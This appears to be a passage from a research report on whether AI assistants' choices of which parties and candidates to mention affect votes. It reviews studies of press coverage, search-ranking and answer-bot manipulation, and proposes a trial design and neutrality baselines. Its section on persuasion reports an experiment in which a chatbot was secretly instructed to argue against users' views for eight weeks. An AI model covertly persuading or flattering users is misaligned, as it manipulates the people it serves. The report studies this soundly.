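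They also looked for months in which coverage rose although support had not. In August 2013, for example, the number of articles rose from 613 to 1,154 while UKIP was losing support. Its support kept falling, from 11% to 8% in November, before it recovered. This is weak evidence that coverage affects support, especially as Britain was about to lift work restrictions on Romanians and Bulgarians, which brought immigration into the news.

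Deacon and Wring (2016), in *The UK Independence Party, populism and the British news media*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They attribute the growth in coverage mainly to UKIP's electoral advances and to changes in how the party and its opponents dealt with the press. The two studies' findings may conflict less than they seem to, because journalists can respond to election results while ignoring small changes in the polls. In Murphy and Devine's model, coverage roughly quadrupled in months with a European election, the kind in which UKIP did best. But coverage didn't simply follow success, since UKIP received 829 articles in the month of the 2004 European election, when it came third, and only 320 in 2009, when it came second.

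### Is all publicity good publicity?

Much of UKIP's coverage was hostile. Loughborough University's *Pints and pratfalls* says that The Sun, a right-leaning tabloid, accused the party of racist or xenophobic attitudes as readily as the left-leaning Daily Mirror did. Support for UKIP held up, and the article cites an international comparison which concluded that "any media coverage advances contentious political figures" by making them visible and giving them legitimacy.

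Some of the evidence fits this claim. In April 2006, David Cameron, then Conservative leader, called UKIP members "fruitcakes", "loonies" and "closet racists". Coverage rose, and UKIP's support rose slightly for three months. Murphy and Devine suggest that hostile stories may help a protest party because its potential voters distrust the newspapers that print them. A reader who wants less immigration may also learn from a critical article that UKIP wants the same.

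But Murphy and Devine didn't measure tone. Their view that the coverage was mostly negative is an impression, so their results can't show that the negative stories were the ones that helped. High visibility also didn't always bring UKIP support. Newspapers mentioned the party more than 2,000 times in the week of the 2016 referendum on EU membership, but a year later its share of the vote fell by 11 percentage points. It had achieved its main aim, and being famous didn't give voters a new reason to support it.

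The tone of coverage matters for parties in general. In Denmark, positive coverage helped parties more than negative coverage did at the same level of visibility. In the experiments with invented politicians, clearly negative headlines removed the advantage of the politician whose name appeared more often. Bad publicity is most likely to help a little-known challenger when it draws attention to a popular position or comes from a source that the party's potential voters distrust, and none of these conditions holds for an established party accused of corruption.

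People who ask an AI assistant about an election presumably trust it to some extent. Its criticism may therefore hurt a party more than the same criticism from a newspaper they dislike, so auditors shouldn't assume that every mention helps the party.

### Priming or learning

If immigration news helps anti-immigrant parties, priming is an obvious explanation. Researchers often test for priming by checking whether opinions on an issue become more closely related to votes after the issue has been in the news. Lenz showed that this pattern can appear without priming.

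In an invented example, two parties in a county, the Civic Union and the Green List, have 100 supporters each. Half of each group want a flood barrier, so opinions on the barrier are unrelated to party choice. The campaign then focuses on the barrier, which the Green List supports and the Civic Union opposes.

| | Green List voters who want the barrier | Civic Union voters who want the barrier | What changed |
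|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | |
| After priming | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 people switched party to match their opinion |
| After learning | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 people switched opinion to match their party |

Under priming, 20 Green List supporters who oppose the barrier move to the Civic Union, and 20 Civic Union supporters who want it move the other way. Under learning, nobody changes their vote, but 20 supporters of each party learn where their party stands and adopt its position. Two separate surveys, taken before and after the campaign, would give the same results in either case, with the correlation between opinion and vote rising from 0 to 0.4.

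Researchers can distinguish priming from learning with a panel survey, in which the same people are interviewed repeatedly. They can correlate people's final votes with the opinions they held before the campaign. In the example, the correlation would be 0.4 under priming and zero under learning.

Lenz used panel data to reanalyse four supposed cases of priming, taking into account who already knew the parties' positions. A stronger link between earlier opinions and votes among these people would be good evidence of priming, because they can't have just learned the positions. Lenz found little sign of one. The apparent priming came largely from people who had just learned the positions and then often adopted the one held by the party or candidate they already preferred.

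Lenz's analyses largely left out people who, in at least one interview, did not name a major party as their choice. *Issue Priming Revisited* (Matthews, 2017) included them and found clear evidence of priming in data from six national elections. This correction matters because people without a settled choice have the most room to change. McCombs and Shaw interviewed such people, and in Denmark they were the ones who responded to what they themselves watched. Lenz's conclusion may well hold for committed partisans but not for the voters who are easiest to move.

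Another reply concerns *projection*, the possibility that viewers in the early television experiments let their overall opinion of Carter shape their rating of him on an issue. *Priming Under Fire* (Hart and Middleton, 2014) tested priming and projection together in a survey experiment and found that influence ran from the issue to the overall rating, as priming predicts. But the experiment measured ratings of a president's performance, whereas Lenz studied opinions on policy, so it doesn't directly address his argument.

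Tesler's distinction between firm and weak attitudes, in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, is consistent with both sides. Many people have no fixed view on a particular policy and can easily adopt their party's, whereas long-held predispositions, such as religious commitment or feelings about social groups, are more likely to be primed. Attitudes to immigration are often linked to feelings about groups, so priming could plausibly explain the gains of anti-immigrant parties.

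For AI assistants, learning may matter at least as much as priming, because most people who ask chatbots about an election want to know the candidates' positions. An assistant that explained only the Green List's position on the barrier would leave Civic Union supporters unaware of their own party's position. They would then have less reason to adopt it, and some might come to favour the Green List's plan.

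### From a measured skew to votes

Suppose an assistant mentions a party twice as often as its 10% poll standing would imply. If this raised support among users as much as a doubling of newspaper coverage raised support for UKIP, the party would gain about 0.7 points among users in the following month. In an election with 10,000 voters, 8% of whom used the assistant, that would be about 6 extra votes.

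The calculation gives a sense of scale, but it isn't a forecast. Murphy and Devine measured what happened when coverage changed, while an audit usually measures a constant difference between parties. If the assistant has mentioned the party too often for two years, the party's 10% may already include most of any effect. A doubling of newspaper coverage also meant many more articles in many outlets. An assistant is only one of a voter's sources, though its users may pay more attention to each mention.

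Evidence from one type of party may not apply to another. The studies of anti-immigrant parties give some reason to worry about ChatGPT's frequent mentions of the radical right before the 2024 European election, but the auditors did not measure the tone of those mentions, and many of the parties were already well known. The review *Media and campaign effects on vote choice* found that research is also uneven across countries. Much of the work on visibility comes from countries with proportional representation, where a few more votes can bring a small party extra seats. Under Britain's first-past-the-post system, UKIP won only one seat in 2015 with 12.6% of the vote.

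*One Bias Fits All?* separates visibility and tone from *agenda bias*, which is how much parties get to address their preferred issues in the news. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about votes should record all three.

With repeated audits, researchers could use Murphy and Devine's test to check whether an assistant's mentions of a party come before or after changes in the party's support. Their monthly series took 13 years to reach 160 observations, but a weekly audit would reach that number in about three years.

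When a company replaces the model behind its AI assistant, the names in the answers may change overnight for reasons unrelated to the polls, which rarely happens with newspapers. If support for a newly prominent party then rose among the assistant's users but not among similar people who don't use it, the change in mentions would be a more convincing explanation than campaign events.

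## Experiments with search engines and AI assistants

Several teams have randomly assigned people to see different search results or AI answers, then measured what they knew, valued or wanted to vote for. Some of these experiments moved preferences by around 20 percentage points. But the search results or answers in those experiments also took a side, so they are weak evidence about the effect of mentions alone.

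### The order of search results

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 people in total for *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015). Epstein reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield* (2023) as part of his testimony to the US Senate.

In four of the experiments, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had competed to be Australia's prime minister in 2010. Most participants knew almost nothing about either. They read short biographies, said how they would vote, used a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes and then voted again. The search engine offered 30 real results linked to real web pages.

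Everyone could read the same 30 pages, and only their order differed. One group saw the pages that made Gillard look better first and those that made Abbott look better last. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. The largest of the four experiments had 2,100 participants, 700 in each group.

| Pages at the top | Gillard's vote before | Gillard's vote after | Change in points |
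|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Gillard | 45.3% | 69.9% | +24.6 |
| Favourable to Abbott | 45.1% | 32.6% | −12.6 |
| Mixed | 47.6% | 53.9% | +6.3 |

Gillard gained 6 points even in the control group, so the 30 pages as a whole seem to have made her look like the better candidate. Allowing for that, each biased order moved the vote by 18 or 19 points. Epstein and Robertson report a larger number, 37.1%, because they use a measure called vote manipulation power:

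$$\mathrm{VMP} = \frac{x' - x}{x}$$

Here *x* is the number of people in the two biased groups who supported the favoured candidate before searching, and *x′* is the number afterwards. In this experiment the number rose from 701 to 961, an increase of 37%. Because about half the participants already supported the favoured candidate, this means that about 19 in every 100 participants switched.

In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig objects that the measure adds the gains of rival candidates, although a real search engine could favour only one of them at a time. In a two-candidate race, readers can correct for this by halving the figure. With three candidates, the figure becomes hard to interpret, and Zweig gives an invented example in which it exceeds 100%.

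The fifth experiment is the most realistic. During India's 2014 general election, the researchers recruited 2,150 undecided people who had not yet voted and who knew the three main candidates well. The vote manipulation power was 10.6%, but Zweig recalculated the gains as a share of everyone in each group and found that the favoured candidates gained between 2% and 4%.

The paper's main claim is that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences by "20% or more". Zweig traces the 20% to a version of the Indian result that leaves out 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate, which raises the figure from 10.6% to 19.8%. Leaving out people who respond in the wrong direction will enlarge almost any effect. Epstein has often said that rankings can shift up to 80% of voters in some groups. That figure comes from moderate Republicans in the experiment with 2,100 Americans,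 though Zweig places it in the Indian one. With so many subgroups to compare, one was likely to have an extreme result by chance.

The basic effect is probably real, though. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* lists 15 works as full or partial replications. The effect also seems much smaller for politicians whom voters already know. The Indian and American experiments differed in many ways, but the same pattern appeared within the American sample, where vote manipulation power was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who knew more.

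These experiments do not isolate the effect of salience, because the rankings changed attention and stance together. Participants spent most of their time on the first page of results, so those who had Gillard's pages at the top mainly read arguments in her favour. Ranking her pages higher may even have increased Abbott's share of mentions, because an article attacking Abbott would count as favourable to Gillard even if it named him in every paragraph. A test of salience would rank pages by how often they name each candidate and use only pages with a neutral tone.

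### One answer instead of a list

AI assistants usually give a single answer, so the user has less to compare. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,736 Americans in three experiments, again using Australian politicians.

Two of the experiments added a short answer in a box above the search results. When the results already favoured a candidate, a box with the same slant made no clear difference (vote manipulation power was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it). When the results were balanced, a slanted box produced 38.6%. These findings are mostly evidence about endorsement, because the text in the box included "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", or the same statement about Abbott.

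The third experiment, with 1,138 people, used an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Participants picked questions from a list of ten and heard answers about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the rivals in Australia's 2019 election. One answer produced a vote manipulation power of 43.8%, four answers 59.5% and six answers 65.8%. If the vote had started evenly split, 43.8% would mean that about 22 in every 100 people switched.

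When a participant asked which candidate wanted a closer relationship with the United States, the assistant replied that Morrison did and that his opponent, Shorten, wanted more trade with Russia and China. The other group heard the same answer with the names swapped. Both versions name each man once, so the number of mentions cannot explain the shift. The policies are the obvious cause, especially for an American audience, although the favoured candidate also came first in the sentence. The experiment is nearly the reverse of a salience test, because it changes the content and holds the number of mentions constant.

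Epstein and colleagues calculate that biased answers could shift more than 2.9 million votes in a US election with 150 million voters, 10% of them undecided. The calculation assumes that every answer before the election favours the same candidate, and that real voters respond like people who have only just heard of both politicians. Participants rated their familiarity with Morrison at 1.14 and with Shorten at 1.05 on a scale of 1 to 10, and they voted within minutes of hearing the answers. The Indian result of 2% to 4% is probably a better guide to an American presidential election, though it too came from pages that favoured a candidate.

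### Voice assistants and a shared agenda

These experiments measured votes rather than whether people came to see an issue as important. *Hey Google, What is in the News?* (2025) describes a study of issue salience among users of a real voice assistant. For seven days in October 2021, 352 people in the Netherlands listed the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important in the news. Of these, 112 got their news mainly from Google Assistant, 126 from Facebook and 114 from the website of the public broadcaster NOS.

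The researchers checked how often each person's issues were among that day's five most common answers. Users of the assistant tended to agree less than users of Facebook or the news site, both with the whole sample and with each other. Facebook users and news site users agreed about equally. The researchers had expected the most agreement among news site users and the least among Facebook users.

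One explanation is that the assistant gave different people different news, and so set a weaker common agenda. But the study was a survey rather than an experiment. People had chosen their own channels, and those who got their news from a smart speaker in 2021 may already have had unusual interests. The study controlled for age, education, political interest and other factors, but it didn't record what the assistant told anyone.

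The result also concerns an older kind of product that mostly played or read out items from news organisations. A chatbot that writes its own answers might well give its users a more uniform picture, and any skew in its choice of issues would then be less likely to cancel out.

### A temporary shift in priorities

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) is the closest thing to a priming experiment with chatbots, though it doesn't concern elections. The participants, 200 US adults, wrote advice about three real dilemmas. In one, a person could take a better job in another city, but their partner liked the city where they lived. After each dilemma, the participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

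For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything, and did not name any values in the instructions. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

People who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Most of the change was in self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. All three models had a similar effect. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

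In the earlier model of a voter who weighs crime against health, the conversations changed the weights but included no argument for a choice. The effect faded quickly, as the accessibility explanation of priming predicts. The whole session usually took about half an hour, so an effect like this would matter only to someone who voted almost immediately after asking a chatbot about the election.

The cause of the shift is less clear. The conversations were unscripted, so the models may have talked more about careers and independence than about family. Talking also took nearly four minutes longer than reading, and people had to write at least five messages, which may have made them think harder about the dilemma. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the interaction from that of the extra time. They could have tested salience by scripting the models to raise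 the same considerations in every conversation but spend more time on some of them with half the participants.

### Learning from chatbots

Chatbots seem to inform people who ask them about politics. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. In the main trial, 1,147 people researched two of four issues (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy), using either a search engine or one of three chatbots. Before and after their research, they rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about all four issues.

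Researching an issue made people agree more with true statements and less with false ones than on issues they hadn't researched. The improvement was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner.

"As effectively" is a little too strong. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, but their margin of error runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The results are therefore consistent with no difference or with one half as large as the improvement itself. The trial used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral without web search, so current assistants could do better or worse.

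Participants also came to agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones on the issues they had looked up, by about the same amount with chatbots as with search. The chatbots in this trial had not been instructed to persuade anyone. A separate trial with 1,711 people compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions instructed to persuade or flatter the user, and found no difference in what people believed. But the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

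The researchers assigned the issues and scored participants' beliefs about them. They didn't test whether an issue became more important to participants or which parties participants heard about. A voter could learn ten true facts from a chatbot, all about the same two parties, and still score well.

A chatbot built for elections can avoid that problem by covering every party. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) describes one that retrieves passages from official party documents and gives balanced, personalised answers. In three experiments aimed at young adults, the chatbot improved knowledge of the parties' positions but had weaker effects on which party people preferred and how they rated the parties.

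This is mildly reassuring about informing voters, but testing a balanced chatbot tells us little about the effects of a skewed one. If a balanced chatbot helps some users discover that they agree with the Green List and others that they agree with the Homeland Party, both groups may change their votes while the parties' average ratings stay the same. The researchers could have tested a skewed version by removing one party's documents for a random half of the users.

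### Persuasion as a yardstick

Experiments on persuasion give a sense of how far chatbots can move opinion when instructed to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they switched a random group to a version with secret instructions. For eight weeks, it argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants kept the ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

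| Type of persuasion | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

The covert effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. If the covert version had no effect on people who never saw a mention, its effect on the rest would be about 1.7 points, still far below 21.

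The comparison also favours the open conversation because participants answered the questions right after it, but may have answered them weeks after a covert remark. In a side experiment about social media, the effect of a slanted conversation fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations within three weeks.

A figure of around 20 points is normal for an openly persuasive chatbot. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that conversations with chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate at state colleges by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video.

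In both conditions the chatbot argued for a position, and the outcome was support for a policy, so 1 point and 21 points are not lower and upper limits for the effect of mentions. A bare mention contains no argument, so it may well have less effect than even the covert version. But a mention can tell a voter that a candidate exists, which could matter a great deal in a crowded primary and has no equivalent in an argument about basic income.

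The number of opportunities also differs. Velez and colleagues had to wait for conversations in which basic income would not seem out of place. An assistant asked "Who is running for governor?" has to choose which names to mention every time, and the user has no reason to find the choice suspicious. But most people rarely or never ask such questions.

The covert experiment could also have tested agenda-setting by asking all participants how important they thought basic income was, since one group heard about it more than the others did. Separating the effect of attention from the effect of argument would have required another group, whose chatbot brought up basic income just as often but didn't take a side.

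### A trial that varies only the mentions

None of the experiments in this section changed how often people read a politician's name while keeping the tone and the information the same. The experiments with invented politicians in balanced headlines came closer, but they used a newspaper and names that readers didn't know.

In a better trial, people would ask an assistant about an election, and the researchers would change the names in its answers. They would vary four things independently, testing every combination.

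| What varies | The two versions | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mention frequency | The candidate appears in one answer out of five, or in four | Length of the answers and what they report about the candidate |
| List position | First or last among the names | The names in the list |
| Tone | Neutral or unfavourable | Number and position of mentions |
| Candidate | Well known or unknown | Everything else in the answer |

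The hardest part is keeping information constant, since each new mention tends to bring a new fact. The assistant could repeat one short description, such as "Jane Hill, a county councillor who wants more buses", so that extra mentions add no information. The researchers should also swap the unknown candidates' names and policies between participants, as Epstein and colleagues did with their answers. Otherwise an apparent effect of frequency might only reflect participants' support for a candidate's policy.

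When an answer leaves out the chosen candidate, it has to mention another in the same space, or the answers will differ in length. Extra mentions of one candidate therefore always mean fewer mentions of others. Rotating the replacements among several minor candidates would keep any one of them from becoming prominent.

The trial should measure recall, perceived viability and choice. Participants could name as many candidates as they remember, estimate each one's chance of winning, and then vote on a ballot that lists everyone. If frequent mentions made an unknown candidate easier to recall but no more likely to win votes, awareness alone would not be enough to change how people vote. If mentions raised both perceived viability and votes, the researchers could add poll figures to half the answers and check whether the advantage disappeared. They should repeat the questions a week or two later,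 because the shift in values vanished within a single session.

Such a trial needs a lot of people. Suppose participants rate their likelihood of voting for a candidate from 0 to 100. The number needed in each of two groups is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the difference to detect. The two *z* values, 1.96 and 0.84, correspond to a 5% two-sided test and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The table uses a standard deviation of 25 points for the ratings. A yes-or-no vote that splits about evenly has a standard deviation of 50 points, so it takes four times as many people.

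| Difference to detect | People per group, 0–100 rating | People per group, yes-or-no vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 390 | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 39,200 |

With 50 people per group, as in the experiment on values, a simple comparison of such ratings could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Also asking people for their preference beforehand would reduce the number of people needed, especially for well-known candidates, about whom opinions are fairly stable. It would help less with candidates nobody has heard of.

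Crossing the four factors reduces the number of participants needed, because each person contributes to every comparison. About 4,900 participants would be enough to detect a 2-point effect of frequency, and the same people could be used to test position and tone. Testing whether frequency matters more for unknown candidates than for well-known ones would require many more people, about 19,600 to detect a 2-point difference between the two effects.

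Researchers can't ethically hide candidates from thousands of voters shortly before a real election. They could use an invented or foreign election whose candidates participants don't know, but participants couldn't vote in it. In a real campaign, researchers could instead give half the participants the assistant's usual answer about who is running, and the other half the same answer with every omitted candidate added. In a race like Arizona's primary for governor, where ChatGPT's lists were always incomplete, this would directly test whether omitting candidates reduces their votes.

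## What share of mentions would be neutral

Several baselines for a neutral share of mentions are reasonable, and a party that gets too many mentions by one baseline can get too few by another. Even a perfect trial of how mentions affect votes wouldn't show how many mentions each party ought to get.

In the worked example, parties A to E received 40%, 30%, 20%, 6.7% and 3.3% of an assistant's mentions. Suppose they hold 35%, 33%, 22%, 10% and 0% of the council's seats, and receive 45%, 25%, 15%, 5% and 10% of local news coverage. E has no seats because it is new and has never run in an election. The table shows each party's mention share divided by its share under each of three standards.

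| Party | Mention share | Ratio to equal shares | Ratio to seats | Ratio to news coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2.00 | 1.14 | 0.89 |
| B | 30% | 1.50 | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| C | 20% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.33 |
| D | 6.7% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| E | 3.3% | 0.17 | undefined | 0.33 |
| Total variation distance | | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

A gets twice an equal share of mentions, slightly more than its seats would justify, and less than its news coverage would. A's rivals could therefore use the equal-share ratio to argue that A is mentioned too often, while A could use the news ratio to argue the opposite, and both ratios would be correct. D gets less than an equal share or its seats would justify, but more than its news coverage would. E has no seats, so its ratio to seats is undefined, but its distance can still be calculated by subtraction.

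A company that picked its baseline after seeing these results would pick seats, because that baseline makes its assistant look best. Auditors should therefore name their baseline before they collect any answers, and preferably report results against several.

### Six possible standards

The argument for equal mentions is that until people have voted, no party has earned more of their attention than another. Equal shares need no data, never go out of date and give new parties a chance. But they depend entirely on who counts as a party. If C split into two parties, the two new parties would together be due a third of all mentions instead of a fifth, without gaining any supporters. A joke candidate would also be due as many mentions as the mayor. Equality works best when the law settles who is standing and the list is short.

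Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, puts more weight on election results than on polls because past votes and seats record what people actually chose, according to its *Evidence of past electoral support and evidence of current support* (2025). The regulator considers at least two rounds of elections and gives the older ones less weight. But a party's share of votes can differ greatly from its share of seats, as Ofcom's figures for England at the 2024 general election show.

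| Party | Share of votes | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 34.4% | 347 | 63.9% |
| Conservatives | 25.9% | 116 | 21.4% |
| Reform UK | 15.3% | 5 | 0.9% |
| Liberal Democrats | 13.2% | 65 | 12.0% |
| Greens | 7.3% | 4 | 0.7% |

If an assistant had given Reform UK 10% of its mentions, that would have been about a third less than the party's share of votes and eleven times its share of seats. Votes seem the better baseline for a question about an election, because seats depend on how a party's supporters are spread across the country. Seats make more sense for a question about what a parliament or council is likely to do.

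Both become outdated. In the 2024 English local elections, Reform UK stood few candidates and won 1.8% of the vote and two seats. Two years later it won roughly 28% of the seats up for election. An assistant that still based its mentions on the 2024 local results in spring 2026 would hardly have mentioned Reform UK.

Polls solve that problem because they can register a new party within weeks, but most local races have no polls. Polls are also imprecise for small parties. If E polls at 8% in a survey of 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 1.7 points, so the ratio of its mention share to its poll share could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.53. Using polls as the baseline is also circular if mentions affect support. An assistant that has rarely mentioned a party for years may have helped to keep its poll rating low, and that low rating then makes the lack of mentions look fair.

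One practical argument for using news coverage as the baseline is that it reflects what many editors thought important that week, and an assistant that learns from the news and searches it will tend to follow it. But if the coverage is lopsided, an assistant that matches it perfectly will be lopsided too, as with ChatGPT's mentions of the radical right before the 2024 European election. A news baseline can show whether an assistant has added a skew of its own, but not whether the result is fair.

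Some journalists would reject all four baselines and say that a party deserves attention when voters need to know about it. On this *public-interest* standard, a mayor gets more space than a challenger because the mayor has a record to examine, and a tiny party gets space if it is the only one to notice that a local bridge is unsafe. This standard is probably closest to what a thoughtful voter wants, but nobody can calculate shares from it, so honest editors will disagree about the right shares and a dishonest editor can defend almost any choice.

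The last standard is relevance to the question. A user who asks about flood defences wants to hear about the parties that have a flood policy. This standard suits assistants better than newspapers, because the user has said what they want to know. It works poorly for "What should I know about the election?", because every party is relevant to that question.

Relevance also makes the overall neutral share depend on what people ask. Let $\pi_q$ be the fraction of all mentions that come from answers on issue *q*, and let $b_{i|q}$ be the share of those mentions that party *i* should get. Its overall baseline is

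$$b_i = \sum_q \pi_q\, b_{i|q}$$

If the Green List should get 60% of mentions in answers about flooding and 10% elsewhere, and answers about flooding contain a tenth of all mentions, its neutral share overall is 15%. After a wet winter, they might contain three tenths, and the neutral share would be 25%. An observed share of 20% would be too high in the first case and too low in the second. Only the companies know what users ask, so outsiders can judge relevance issue by issue but not overall.

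### Neutral rules instead of neutral shares

Perhaps neutrality depends on whether an assistant chooses names by a fair procedure, not on the shares that result. It might list every candidate on the ballot, put them in random order, or follow a published rule that applies to all parties.

People who will never agree on the right share of mentions for the Homeland Party may agree on a rule before they know whom it will help. A rule is also easier to check. States United needed only a list of who was running, not a baseline, to find that ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete. One answer with a missing name is enough to show that the rule was broken, whereas it takes hundreds of answers to establish a skew in visibility.

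But choosing a procedure can also mean choosing a baseline. Suppose an assistant has room for one party in each short answer and picks it by lottery. The lottery prevents favouritism, but someone still has to set the odds. If all five parties have the same chance, they get equal shares of mentions in the long run. If their chances match their seats, they get mentions in proportion to their seats, and E, which has none, never appears.

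Publishing a rule for choosing whom to mention doesn't make the rule fair. "Name the parties with the most web pages about them" is clear, mechanical and the same for everyone, but it would help parties that are already well known. A full list comes closest to avoiding this problem, though the assistant still has to decide how much to write about each name.

### How broadcasters share out attention

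Broadcasters have faced these choices for decades, and different countries have settled on different answers.

| Country | What the rule covers | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Candidates' appearances on broadcast stations, outside exempt news programmes | Comparable opportunities for rivals |
| United Kingdom | Election coverage on television and radio | Weight according to past and current support, and a full list in local reports |
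| France (2022 presidential election) | Speaking time and airtime on television and radio | Shares based on support and campaigning, then equality |
| Germany | Public services to parties, including free airtime | Shares graded by a party's importance, with a minimum |

The American rule comes from section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934. If a station lets one legally qualified candidate use its airwaves, it must give the others running for that office an equal opportunity. According to guidance from the FCC (2026), the federal broadcasting regulator, this means comparable time and placement, not identical minutes, and rivals have to request it. The rule applies to candidates' own appearances, not to how much presenters talk about them.

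In 1959, Congress exempted genuine newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events from the equal time rule to encourage more campaign coverage. To qualify as a news interview, a programme must choose its guests for newsworthiness and not to help or harm a candidate. This legal version of the public-interest standard has predictably caused disputes. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) recounts that the FCC long read the exemption broadly enough to cover *The Tonight Show*. In January 2026, the FCC announced that it would no longer presume that late-night and daytime talk shows qualify, and it soon confirmed that it was investigating ABC's *The View*.

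ABC replied that the FCC itself had ruled the programme exempt in 2002, according to Noveck (2026) in *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*. The show has booked fewer candidates since February, Tani (2026) reported in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*. Because rivals can claim airtime under the rule only after a candidate has appeared, the safest choice for a broadcaster is to invite no candidates.

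Britain's rule is looser. Ofcom's *Section six* (2024) requires broadcasters to give "due weight" to parties and independent candidates during an election period, taking account of past support, current support or both. Broadcasters must also consider appropriate coverage for those with "significant views and perspectives", which could include a small party with something new to say. The rules still applied to two by-elections in summer 2026, according to Ofcom's *Note to broadcasters election programming in the election period* (2026).

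Due weight is very different from proportional coverage. Election Analysis' *Polls over policy in UK-wide TV news coverage of Elections* counted substantial references to parties in coverage of the 2026 Scottish election. The Scottish National Party (SNP) and Labour had 10 each, the Conservatives and Reform UK 7 each, the Liberal Democrats 5 and the Greens 4. The analysts judged the broadcasters' coverage to be broadly in line with recent results and polls.

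In these counts, the SNP received 23% of the references, although it had won 40.3% of the regional list vote at the previous Scottish election. The Liberal Democrats, with 5.1% of that vote, received almost 12%. An auditor using past votes alone would have reported a large skew against the SNP. However, regulators seem to accept coverage that is considerably more even between large and small parties than their vote shares, and 43 references are too few to measure small differences reliably.

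Section Six also has a purely procedural rule that any report on a particular constituency must list every candidate and their party once nominations have closed. A radio station that repeats the report that day can direct listeners to a full list elsewhere. Under a separate rule, broadcasters are required to invite a candidate to take part only if the candidate's party, or the candidate if independent, has significant past or current support.

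France applied two standards during its 2022 presidential campaign. In the months before the election, broadcasters had to divide time equitably, based on candidates' past results, poll standing and how actively they campaigned. In the official campaign, the last two weeks before the first round, all 12 candidates were entitled to equal time. Nathalie Arthaud, who won 0.6% of the vote, was entitled to as much time as Emmanuel Macron, who won 27.8%. Outside campaigns, broadcasters give a third of politicians' speaking time to the president and government and divide the rest equitably.

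The French regulator also measured something fairly close to salience. Besides speaking time for candidates and their supporters, it measured airtime, which included reports about a candidate. It excluded explicitly unfavourable reports, so they couldn't count towards a candidate's fair share.

Germany's Political Parties Act (section 5) says that public authorities must treat parties equally when providing facilities or services, but may vary how much each party gets according to its importance, judged mainly by past election results. A party with a parliamentary group in the Bundestag must get at least half as much as any other party. Courts have applied this principle to the free airtime public broadcasters give parties for election advertisements.

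German courts have allowed broadcasters more freedom over editorial programmes. In 2002 the Constitutional Court refused to make public broadcasters include the leader of the Free Democrats in a debate between the two politicians with a realistic chance of becoming chancellor.

A German-style scale for the five parties might give A and B four units each, C three, D two and E one, which makes their shares 28.6%, 28.6%, 21.4%, 14.3% and 7.1%. The assistant's mentions are at a distance of 0.13 from these shares. A gets 1.4 times its share, and D and E each get just under half of theirs. The scale is a sensible compromise, but the units are a matter of judgement, and a scale that gave the largest parties more weight would also satisfy the law.

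### Whether any of these rules bind an assistant

None of the four broadcasting rules covers an AI assistant's answers. The FCC writes that its regulations "do not apply to cable channels or other forms of distribution", and justifies them on the grounds that stations use the airwaves, a scarce public resource. Ofcom's code and the French rules cover broadcasters, and the German act binds public authorities. Extending the American rule to AI assistants would also raise constitutional objections. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in newspapers, and a company could argue that its assistant's answers deserve similar protection.

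The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the act (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT poses, including risks to electoral processes.

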